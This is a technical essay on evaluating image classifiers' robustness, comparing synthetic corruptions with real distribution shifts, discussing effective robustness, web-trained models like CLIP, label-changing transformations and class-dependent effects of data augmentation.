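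ImageNetV2 shows how much accuracy can depend on changes that nobody has listed. Recht and colleagues collected it in 2019 to reproduce the original ImageNet test set with new photographs. People recognise the objects in both sets about equally well, but networks consistently do worse on the new one. No known formula turns the old photographs into the new ones, and testing every fog density and camera angle would not have predicted the loss. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that real datasets contain various natural shifts that may go unnoticed. Critics of testing with transformed images conclude that only new photographs can test for changes nobody has listed.

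With new photographs, the tester also doesn't need to assume that O(x') = O(x), because people label each new picture directly. But the tester usually lacks the image pairs needed to check prediction preservation, and it is impossible to tell from a low score which change caused the errors.

### Separating robustness from ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared the two kinds of test by running 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a method meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, although these add up to 194, not 204. The synthetic tests included 38 image corruptions, some of them from ImageNet-C, and adversarial attacks that could change an image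 only within a small norm bound.

Seven tests used unaltered pictures: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four sets of video frames. In two of the video tests, a model gets credit for a frame only if it also labels up to 20 similar neighbouring frames correctly. These two tests measure worst-case robustness across the changes the camera recorded.

A model that is better on ordinary photographs is usually better on new ones too, whether or not anyone tried to make it robust. Taori and colleagues therefore ask how much better a model does than its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call this quantity effective robustness:

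ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ordinary test photographs, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new ones, and β is the accuracy on the new ones expected of a standard model with the same acc₁. To find β, each accuracy p is converted to ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and a straight line is fitted through the standard models.

For example, suppose the line predicts that the odds of a correct answer halve on the new photographs. A model that is right 80% of the time should then drop from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%. A model that is right 90% of the time should drop from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. The two models' accuracies come from an example by Taori and colleagues, and the line is invented.

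| Model | Ordinary photographs | New photographs | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 |
| B | 90 | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 |

Model B is still slightly more accurate on the new photographs, so a buyer should prefer it. Effective robustness is more useful for judging a training method, but it can mislead there too. In one of the tests with neighbouring video frames, ResNet-50 networks trained against norm-ball changes averaged 4.3 points above the line, but they were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness and argue that a useful method must improve both relative and effective robustness.

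### What helped in 2020

Ordinary accuracy accounted for practically all of the variation in the standard models' results on ImageNetV2 and for 95% on ObjectNet. Most methods for increasing robustness left a model's accuracy on new photographs close to what its ordinary accuracy predicted. For example, one ResNet-50 combined AugMix with DeepAugment, which makes training pictures by running photographs through an image-translation network with distorted weights. It averaged 58.3% accuracy on corrupted pictures, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.1 points, compared with −0.8.

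Larger and more diverse training sets were the only intervention that helped on several kinds of new photographs. A network trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points higher on ImageNetV2 than expected from its accuracy on the original ImageNet test set, and some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points higher than expected. EfficientNet-L2, one of the best models, used 300 million extra training pictures and lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures scored 0.2 points lower than expected.

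Taori and colleagues also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, with as little as 1/32 of the pictures per class or 1/8 of the classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, so more pictures of the same kind don't seem to be enough to improve it. This suggests that the large datasets help because they are more diverse, although the study didn't vary diversity separately from their other properties.

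To find out whether synthetic tests predict real ones, they correlated the two kinds of effective robustness across the non-standard models. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy under corruption and ImageNetV2. The table comes from a more detailed analysis in the appendix, which gives 0.25 for the same pair.

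| Real test | All corruptions | Brightness | Fog | Norm-ball attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Single video frames | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.64 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The link is weak for the two collections of new photographs but not for the video frames. The video rows are for ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which has the larger correlation of the two video sets. The high value for norm-ball attacks makes sense, because neighbouring frames differ by small changes to many pixels. Training against such attacks also lowers accuracy under changes like contrast, which may explain the negative value for fog.

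Even where the correlation is higher, training on the corruption may not help. Networks trained on brightened pictures, for example, had no substantial effective robustness on new photographs. The correlation for brightness also depends on how the tester prepares the pictures. It is 0.56 on ImageNetV2 with the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed as JPEGs, but 0.34 when a program alters the pictures in memory. Compression may therefore account for part of the higher figure.

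These results describe the models of 2020, most of which were trained only on ImageNet. They also depend on which real test set is used. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the line.

### Synthetic and real weather on the street

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about synthetic tests. They examined networks for segmenting street scenes, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street pictures taken in ordinary weather in Germany and neighbouring countries.

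For the synthetic test, Agnihotri and colleagues applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to Cityscapes validation images. They used only severity level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, a set of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They scored models in both tests with the usual overlap measure for segmentation, averaged over the classes, and calculated how strongly the two scores were correlated across models.

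| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models, though not for every condition. The correlations don't measure how closely absolute scores match. A model could lose 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow, and the correlation across models could still be perfect.

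The low value for brightness is unsurprising because the ImageNet-C formula lightens pictures, while night darkens them. For fog, a likely reason is that the pixel formula does not account for distance, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) notes that benchmark programs also use the same fixed settings for every picture. It is less clear why simulated frost matches real fog better. The frost program overlays a partly transparent picture of ice on the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that this may affect a network much as fog does.

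The difference between frost and fog may also be chance. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of a network that extracts features) trained on Cityscapes. If these models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog and from 0.40 to 0.85 for frost. Many of them are closely related, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The interval for snow, 0.72 to 0.94, is well above zero.

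### How better models produce a correlation

Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy before correlating, while Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores. This difference alone can turn a correlation near 0 into one near 1. The four models below are invented.

| Model | Ordinary pictures | Synthetic snow | Real snow | Synthetic, minus expected | Real, minus expected |
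|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 32 | 19 | +2 | −1 |
| B | 60 | 38 | 33 | −2 | +3 |
| C | 70 | 48 | 37 | −2 | −3 |
| D | 80 | 62 | 51 | +2 | +1 |

The best-fitting lines predict that a model loses 20 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow. The last two columns have a correlation of exactly 0, so doing better than expected in synthetic snow doesn't predict doing better than expected in real snow. A tester who saw only the raw scores in the two kinds of snow, which have a correlation of 0.97, might conclude that the snow program works very well. The ordinary test already ranks the four models correctly, so the snow program doesn't improve the ranking.

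Something similar could be happening in the street-scene study. A larger benchmark from the same group, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), tested 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Detectors with higher ordinary scores did clearly better under their worst corruption. For segmentation, the paper's text reports "some correlation", while its summary table reports a strong one. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary Cityscapes scores predict the ACDC scores. If that correlation were also about 0.76, the corruptions would have added little to the prediction.

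But ordinary accuracy can't easily explain the whole pattern. All the correlations come from the same models, so if general quality drove everything, synthetic fog should also have predicted real fog well. The snow program may capture something specific about snow, or snow may separate good and bad models more widely than fog does, which would also raise the correlation. A tester could distinguish these explanations by controlling for ordinary accuracy, which needs no new photographs.

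The right calculation depends on the purpose. A car maker choosing between finished models wants the one that works best in snow, regardless of why, so the raw correlation is relevant. A researcher testing whether a training method makes models handle snow better needs the comparison with expected accuracy.

### What else differs between the two studies

The real tests were also very different from each other. ACDC contains snow and fog, and the synthetic test included programs meant to imitate both. ImageNetV2 does not focus on any particular weather or camera fault, so there was less reason to expect robustness to blur and noise to help on it.

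The correlations also come from different kinds of model. Agnihotri and colleagues compared architectures trained on the same street scenes. Taori and colleagues would have classed most of these as standard models and used them to fit the line. They calculated their correlations only for models with special training or extra data, and so tested whether deliberate attempts to increase robustness carry over to new photographs.

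There was little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Most models were within about a percentage point of the line, and a single model's accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point because the test set has 10,000 pictures. Testing all models on the same pictures cancels some of this error, but the rest makes any correlation look weaker than it is.

A follow-up on another task shows that the choice of synthetic test can reverse the ranking of two systems. *Failure or Drift?* (Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) compared DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two learned programs that work out a camera's route from its video, on 115 altered versions of one drive. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 comparisons when the video was altered with pixel formulas, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 comparisons when the changes used depth or other physical structure.

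They then compared combined changes, such as rain and lower contrast, to real drives from the 4Seasons dataset. The table shows how many metres smaller DROID-SLAM's error was.

| Condition | Synthetic | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 17.96 | 16.40 |
| Fog, compared with real winter | 2.27 | 5.15 |
| Brightness and contrast, compared with real evening | 5.51 | −10.85 |

The synthetic tests correctly predicted the better tracker in two of three conditions, but random guessing would do at least that well half the time. There was only one real drive per condition, each on a different route from the synthetic test, and the better tracker also varied between routes in clear weather. Adding physical detail to the transformations didn't always improve the prediction. DPVO did better at every severity when only brightness was changed, as it did on the real evening drive, but DROID-SLAM did better when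 contrast was changed as well.

### Models trained on the web

Much larger training sets have since changed what both kinds of test measure. In 2020, a network trained on ImageNet had been given few sketches, so its accuracy on sketches showed how well it handled unfamiliar kinds of images. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, including many sketches, so its accuracy on them does not measure the same thing.

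Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-copies in the training data explain CLIP's results. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then removed every picture from CLIP's web training data that was even more similar to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million pictures. When they trained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on the standard ImageNet test set would score about 14%, based on the usual trend, so CLIP's effective robustness, its margin over that expected score, was still about 31 points.

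That filter removed close matches but left other drawings. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from renditions such as sketches and paintings. They used it to examine a similar set from the 2023 study, filtered against six test sets at once, and found that at least 6.4% of the pictures, or about 12 million, were still renditions. CLIP trained on 57 million natural images alone did noticeably worse on renditions. CLIP can therefore recognise a sketch without having seen a close match, but much of this ability comes from having seen other sketches.

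Both experiments concern drawings rather than weather. If the same holds for snow, a web-trained model may handle a snowy sign well because it has seen many other snowy pictures. Its score would then poorly predict how it performs in conditions that are rare on the web.

More web data doesn't improve every kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. The models did about equally well on renditions but differed sharply in robustness to changes in brightness and hue. Careful data selection mattered more than volume, which fits the uneven results of 2020.

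Differences in robustness between models may come from preprocessing rather than training data. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers tended to be less robust to Gaussian noise than transformers trained on labelled images. It traced the difference mainly to preprocessing, which subtracts a fixed mean from the pixel values and divides by a fixed standard deviation. Changing these constants made the CLIP models more robust.

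Effective robustness is also harder to interpret for these models. The line β comes from networks trained on ImageNet, whose test photographs resemble their training data, whereas ImageNet is a new dataset for CLIP. In the 2023 experiment, adding ImageNet's training pictures to the web data raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.1% to 68.7%, while its accuracy on ObjectNet fell slightly, from 44.8% to 44.0%. Its effective robustness fell mostly because β predicted a higher ObjectNet accuracy from the higher ImageNet accuracy. The weak correlations of 2020 therefore can't be assumed to hold for web-trained models, and would have to be measured again with a baseline that suits them.

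### LAION-C and changes that are still new

The older corruptions are already common on the web, so Li and colleagues built LAION-C from distortions that are rare there. They applied six distortions, each at five levels, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as "bird" and "boat". The full set has more than 130,000 pictures.

Across nine models trained on the same two billion web pictures, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common tests of unfamiliar pictures.

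Li and colleagues also checked that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. They further trained a large vision transformer, originally trained on web pictures, on distorted photographs. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, before and after this further training.

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
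| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in bent vertical strokes | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitch | Shifts horizontal segments and colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes neighbouring squares lighter and darker | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping figures | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over the picture | 24.6 | 67.4 |

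The high scores after training show that most of the pictures still contain usable clues, but not that a person could use them. Li and colleagues suspect that the retrained network used clues that people don't. They also set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. Where people can only guess, the label oracle should arguably return ⊥, even if a network predicts the original label.

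LAION-C can't replace tests on photographs of real conditions. Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenge current models, so low scores are partly a result of the design. The results show that the best models can classify pictures unlike almost anything on the web, which is good evidence against the view that these models only handle familiar corruptions. But LAION-C doesn't test whether a model that does well on mosaics and stickers also does better on photographs taken at dusk or in sleet.

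### Photographing one scene in several conditions

The disagreement about synthetic weather could be settled by an experiment that compares real and synthetic versions of the same scenes. ACDC already pairs its bad-weather photographs with clear ones from roughly the same places, so altering those clear pictures instead of Cityscapes would be a cheap start. A stricter version would use fixed cameras:

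1. Photograph several hundred street scenes in clear weather, rain, fog and snow, and at night.
2. Take a second clear picture of each scene on another day, to measure how much scores change because traffic and other details have changed.
3. Ask people to label every picture separately, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer.
4. Make synthetic versions of the clear pictures with pixel formulas, depth-based programs and learned generators, setting δ to match the visibility measured on the day.
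5. Run many different models on all the pictures, and calculate how far each is above or below the score that its clear-weather accuracy predicts.

If models that do better than expected in synthetic snow also do better than expected in real snow, the program measures something specific to snow. About 30 models would usually be enough to detect a remaining correlation of 0.5, if they aren't all closely related. The pairs would also show whether a model fails on the same scenes in both kinds of snow.

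Recent datasets cover parts of this experiment. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) shows each scene in several synthetic conditions, but compares these images with real bad-weather pictures of other scenes. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow until selected image statistics fall within the range found in real weather. It states that this matching doesn't test whether the ranking of models carries over to real weather.

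This comparison is needed however realistic the altered pictures look. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of vision-language models accepted 92.5% of the snow scenes from the best generators as snow, compared with 91.7% of real ones. The altered scenes still differed from real bad-weather pictures in their underlying structure because they were made from pictures of clear days. Conversely, the synthetic snow that Agnihotri and colleagues used looks unlike real snow to a person, but it had the highest correlation in their study.

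A good result would justify using a particular program that adds snow to images to compare models for snowy streets. It wouldn't cover changes that nobody has listed, like those between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, so a developer would still need new photographs from the places where the system will run.

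## Whether one set of transformations can preserve every label

Most definitions of the transformation set S(x) use the same limits for every image, but a transformation can preserve one image's label and change another's. For example, a handwritten 0 or 8 keeps its label when turned upside down, but people read an upside-down 6 as a 9. A test that allows half-turns for every digit will therefore mark some correct answers as wrong. Forbidding half-turns altogether would leave out changes that a network should handle.

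Whether a transformation preserves the label depends on the class in the digit example, but it can also depend on the individual image. Cropping a photograph to its left half keeps a cow that stands on the left and removes one on the right, although both photographs have the label "cow".

Whether a transformation preserves the label also depends on which labels the task uses. Miao, Rainforth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* that a yellow leaf recoloured green is still a leaf, but a lemon recoloured green becomes a lime. If the only labels were "leaf" and "fruit", recolouring would preserve both. A mirror flip preserves the label in many photographic tasks, but *ActiveAugment* (2026) notes that it can make the label wrong for a digit or for a medical image in which left and right matter.

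### Too sensitive or too invariant

Most work on robustness tries to stop networks from changing their answer when the label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues study the opposite fault, in which a network keeps its answer although the change has given the image a new label. For a correctly classified image x and a changed version x' within the permitted range, the two faults are

excessive sensitivity: f(x') ≠ f(x), although O(x') = O(x)

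excessive invariance: f(x') = f(x), although O(x') is a different label

In one example, changing 20 of the 784 pixels in a picture of a 3 turns it into a 5. Moving the 3 sideways can change more than 20 pixels and still leave it a 3. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x another label. Suppose a developer makes a network robust to every change up to size ε.

- If ε is smaller than ε\*(x), the permitted range excludes the 5, but it also excludes the shifted 3, which the network may still get wrong.
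- If ε is larger than ε\*(x), the range includes the 5, and a network that is robust over the whole range has to call it a 3.

No choice of ε prevents both faults, because the distance puts some images with a new label closer than some with the old one.

### Digits altered within the permitted distance

Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 test digits from MNIST to find out how often this happens. For each digit, a program rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes until it found a similar one. It then moved each pixel value of the original towards that digit's, by at most 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version limited the number of changed pixels instead, and its successful alterations changed a median of 25 pixels. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

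Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label.

| Limit on the change | Altered by | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | Program | 55% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 per pixel | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 per pixel | Hand | 88% |

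One of the networks tested has a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, its correct answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time. But its label matched the one people gave on only 63% of these digits (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

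The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong answer for many of these images. The network almost always repeated the original label, so its agreement with people nearly equals the share of digits that had kept their label, which was 63% (100 − 37) and 12% (100 − 88). The 12% reflects what a person can do on purpose within the permitted range, but a random change of the same size would probably produce a new digit very rarely.

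Networks built to resist pixel changes did worse on these images than an ordinary network. Among the program's successful alterations at 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network agreed with people on 51%, while a robust network called Binary-ABS agreed on 8%. Binary-ABS had scored 60% on a standard test that uses changes of the same size and keeps the original labels.

Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains clean, centred digits and few that lie between two classes. A network can therefore succeed using clues that have little to do with a digit's shape. One example from Tramèr and colleagues is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST and survives large pixel changes. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than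 the ordinary network.

### Why a perfect distance would solve the task

A better measure of distance would place every image closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance aligned with the oracle, and they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Keep one labelled example of each class. A new image is closer to the example of its own class than to any other example, so the label of the nearest example is always correct.
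2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

With an aligned distance, ten labelled digits would be enough to classify every MNIST image correctly, so nobody would need to train a robust network.

Alignment is a very strict requirement. A picture of a stop sign at night would have to be closer to every other picture of a stop sign than to any picture of another sign. A robustness test only needs an S(x) that contains no image with a different label, even if it leaves out most images with the same label. The set that contains only x meets this requirement, though it is useless for testing. So the lemma rules out a general rule that finds every label-preserving change and nothing else, but it does not rule out using a cautious range of changes that people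 have checked.

### From pixel distances to rotation and weather

A similar argument applies to transformations. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, consider a classifier that is fully invariant to a transformation. If a group of images that the transformation turns into one another contains several labels, the classifier can be right about only one of them. Its best choice is the most common one, so

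minimum error = sum over all groups of [ share of images in the group − share with the group's most common label ]

Suppose that 12% of all digits are 6s and 8% are 9s, and that each image of a 6 is 1.5 times as common as the 9 it becomes when rotated by 180 degrees. A classifier that always gives an image the same label after this rotation does best by labeling both "6", which makes it wrong on every 9. Its error rate is therefore at least 8%, and more training data or a larger network can't lower that minimum.

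Only transformed images that occur in the data count towards the lower bound on error. A 0 rotated by 180 degrees occurs with the same label, while a rotated 6 occurs as a 9. A rotated 4 looks like nothing in the dataset, so treating it as a 4 doesn't raise the bound. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) suggests that such transformations may help a network learn, though Wang and colleagues show that they can also do harm. In either case, good accuracy on ordinary data is not evidence that the transformed images had the right labels.

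Most natural changes are less likely to turn one class into another than the results on MNIST suggest. A perturbation within a norm ball can turn one digit into another, but rotation cannot do this to most digits. Dense fog and snow usually leave an image with no correct label rather than a different one. Some transformations do turn one class into another, however, including cropping, which is one of the most common in training.

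### Cars that look like wheels

Developers use random cropping to make models more accurate. A program cuts out part of each training photograph, often as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, found that random cropping raised the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 63.5% to 70.1%, but that about 12% of the classes did worse with it, by as much as 22 percentage points.

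Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, explain how this can happen. Suppose a crop changes the correct label but the program keeps the old one, y. A network that fits its training data perfectly then gives f(x') = y although O(x') ≠ y, so it has learned a mistake. Real networks don't fit every crop, but wrong labels still train them toward the same kind of mistake.

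Wrong labels in one class can lower accuracy on another. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, give the example of a crop that shows only the wheel of a car. The crop keeps the label "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for pictures of wheels, and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls.

The best-known case is the class "barn spider". Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with different minimum crop sizes. Accuracy on this class fell from 63% when every crop kept at least 70% of the photograph to 47% when a crop could keep as little as 8%. Balestriero and colleagues had found a similar fall, from 68% to 46%.

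Changed labels can't explain all the harm to individual classes, because training methods that don't alter pictures, such as weight decay, which penalizes large network weights, can also cause it. Balestriero and colleagues tested each ImageNet class for evidence that a method had failed to help. At the 99% confidence level, they found such evidence for 2.6% of classes when ResNet-50 was trained with cropping and 15.3% when it was trained with weight decay. For a vision transformer trained with cropping, the share was 0.7%, no more than chance could produce.

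How much cropping a class tolerates also varies between datasets. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Accuracy on coats began to fall when crops removed 10% of the picture's height and width, and was close to zero at 43%. Accuracy on sandals was highest at 36%. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the cropped pictures no longer match their labels, because heavier cropping also makes objects look bigger in training than in the test, which can reduce accuracy by itself.

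### Photographs with several correct labels

Kirichenko and colleagues then asked how much of the harm was real. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs have several that a person would accept. Other researchers had used large models to suggest further labels for the test photographs and had people check them. Kirichenko and colleagues rescored their networks with these labels, counting any valid one as correct.

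With the original labels, 83 classes were more than 4 points less accurate under the strongest cropping than at their best cropping strength. When any of several valid labels counted as correct, the number fell to 37, and no class lost more than 11 points. The strongest cropping now gave "barn spider" its highest accuracy, so most of that class's earlier fall from 63% to 47% came from the network predicting a different acceptable label.

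Even the remaining losses may be slightly overestimated. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per class, so two photographs change a class's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and comparing with the best of several results exaggerates a loss.

Kirichenko and colleagues also sorted the confusions that stronger cropping made worse, leaving out animals because their labels contain many errors.

| Relation between the two classes | Example | Share of confusions |
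|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Frying pan and wok | 53% |
| Objects that often appear together | Academic gown and mortarboard | 21% |
| Practically the same thing | Sunglass and sunglasses | 16% |
| Unrelated objects | Bath towel and pillow | 10% |

Answering "sunglasses" for "sunglass" is harmless, but answering "academic gown" for a picture that shows only a mortarboard is a real mistake. It arises because the program had cropped a photograph labelled "academic gown" to show only the hat. Confusions between unrelated objects are the rarest but potentially the most serious.

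Existing label errors may make the problem worse. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) derives bounds suggesting that transforming training images amplifies the uncertainty from wrong labels and makes learning less stable. The analysis doesn't depend on a particular transformation, so correcting the original labels could matter as much as choosing better crops.

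### Narrower ranges, or a range for each class

The simplest remedy is to use a smaller range for everything, but the networks of Kirichenko and colleagues show its drawback. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent, measured with the original labels.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 most affected | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Mild for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
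| None for the harmed classes | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Milder for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

Mild cropping helps the affected classes most but lowers average accuracy by about two points. In a test, a narrower range leaves more of the harmless changes untested.

The third row repeats an idea of Balestriero and colleagues, who stopped cropping images from the classes that cropping had harmed. Accuracy on those classes fell further, possibly because the program still cropped the other classes. In the wheel example, leaving pictures of wheels uncropped doesn't help if the program still crops wheels out of pictures of cars and labels them "car".

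Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for labels that the network had begun to apply wrongly more often, such as "car", and cropped photographs of those classes less. For each of these classes, they chose the cropping strength that gave the fewest total errors, counting both wrong uses of the label and failures to use it. Accuracy on the 50 affected classes rose by 2.4 points (given as 2.5% in the paper), and average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. To count the errors, they first had to train networks at many strengths. They also counted errors on the same photographs used for the final scores, so the gain on new photographs may be smaller.

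A network can also learn the ranges itself. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (Mahan, Kvinge and Doster, 2021), each class k has its own largest angle θₖ, and training minimises

average loss − λ · (average of θₖ² over the classes)

The second term widens each class's range of rotations until the extra rotation begins to cause errors. In one experiment, the training and test images contained 6s and 9s turned by up to 45 degrees and other digits turned by any angle. A single range learned for all digits settled at about 119 degrees, which is far too wide for a 6. Learning a separate range for each class raised accuracy from 96.9% to 97.5%.

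On ten classes of natural pictures, including crabs and skyscrapers, using a separate rotation range for each class lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 72.5%, though it helped with crabs, which appear at many angles. One difficulty is choosing the range for a test image, because the method also rotates test images and averages the network's answers. Mahan and colleagues have the network guess the class first, and a wrong guess leads to the wrong range.

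Results from Bouchacourt and colleagues also suggest that class-specific ranges could help, although they found no significant gain on ImageNet from training with different transformations for each class. They transformed one photograph and measured whether its features in a network moved closer to those of another photograph from the same class. No single transformation consistently increased similarity for all classes. The best one for each class raised it by 3.4% on average, and rotation raised it most for textiles such as velvet and wool.

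Another approach is to balance the classes during training. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) treats training as a game between two players and reports smaller accuracy gaps between classes on five datasets. A gap can shrink because the best classes get worse, so a buyer should check each class's accuracy as well as the gap.

### A range for each image

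A range for each class still treats the cow on the left and the cow on the right alike. Miao and colleagues use a small second network that looks at each image and proposes a distribution p of changes for it. The two networks train together to minimise

E[ ℓ(f(G(x, δ)), y) − λ·H(p) ], over random (x, y) and δ drawn from p

The entropy H rewards variety, as it did in the search for harmful viewpoints, while the loss discourages changes that remove what the classifier needs. The program adjusts λ during training to keep the variety within set limits. For crops, the second network assigns a probability to each rectangle in a large set, so it can favour the part of the picture that contains the object.

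The table shows accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small pictures.

| Cropping | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.1 |
| Learned for each class | 60.6 |
| One learned distribution for all images | 63.2 |
| Random, with a hand-tuned range | 64.5 |
| Learned for each image | 66.0 |

The advantage over a carefully tuned range is 1.5 points. Learning crops for each class did worse than ignoring the class, probably because the class is unknown at test time and the program had to use random crops instead.

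Colour changes gave a similar result on photographs of raw food taken under 46 kinds of light. A network trained on eight of them without colour changes was correct on 87.8% of test images. Accuracy was 87.3% with random changes and 89.6% with changes chosen for each image.

However, which changes count as safe depends on the classifier itself. If it learns to classify wheels as "car", a crop that leaves only the wheel causes no loss, so the second network isn't trained to avoid it. Photographs labelled "wheel" in the training data help prevent this mistake, but objects missing from the data have no such safeguard. The lemma on distances suggests that this circularity is hard to escape, since identifying perfectly which changes preserve the label would require knowing the label.

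Newer methods try to read the range from the data. Urbano, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *RECON*, use unlabelled images to learn which angles are normal for a given shape:

1. A network describes each image by a code for its shape and an angle relative to an arbitrary reference picture.
2. For each image, the program finds the ten images with the most similar shape codes.
3. It averages their angles and treats the result as the shape's natural pose.
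4. The spread of the angles around that pose gives the normal range.

The program can then turn a new image to its natural pose before it goes to an existing classifier. This raised the accuracy of a classifier trained on upright digits from 65% to 91% on digits turned by up to 60 or 90 degrees, depending on the class. An alternative that used class labels in training reached 95%. On clothes, the method of Urbano and colleagues reached 82% and the alternative reached 79%.

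The method also distinguishes 6 from 9, whereas the network it builds on gives both the same reference picture. But the test digits were rotated by at most 90 degrees, and no program can recover the original label from a picture of a 6 turned upside down. The method also learns which poses are common, but a rare pose can still preserve the label, as with an upside-down stop sign.

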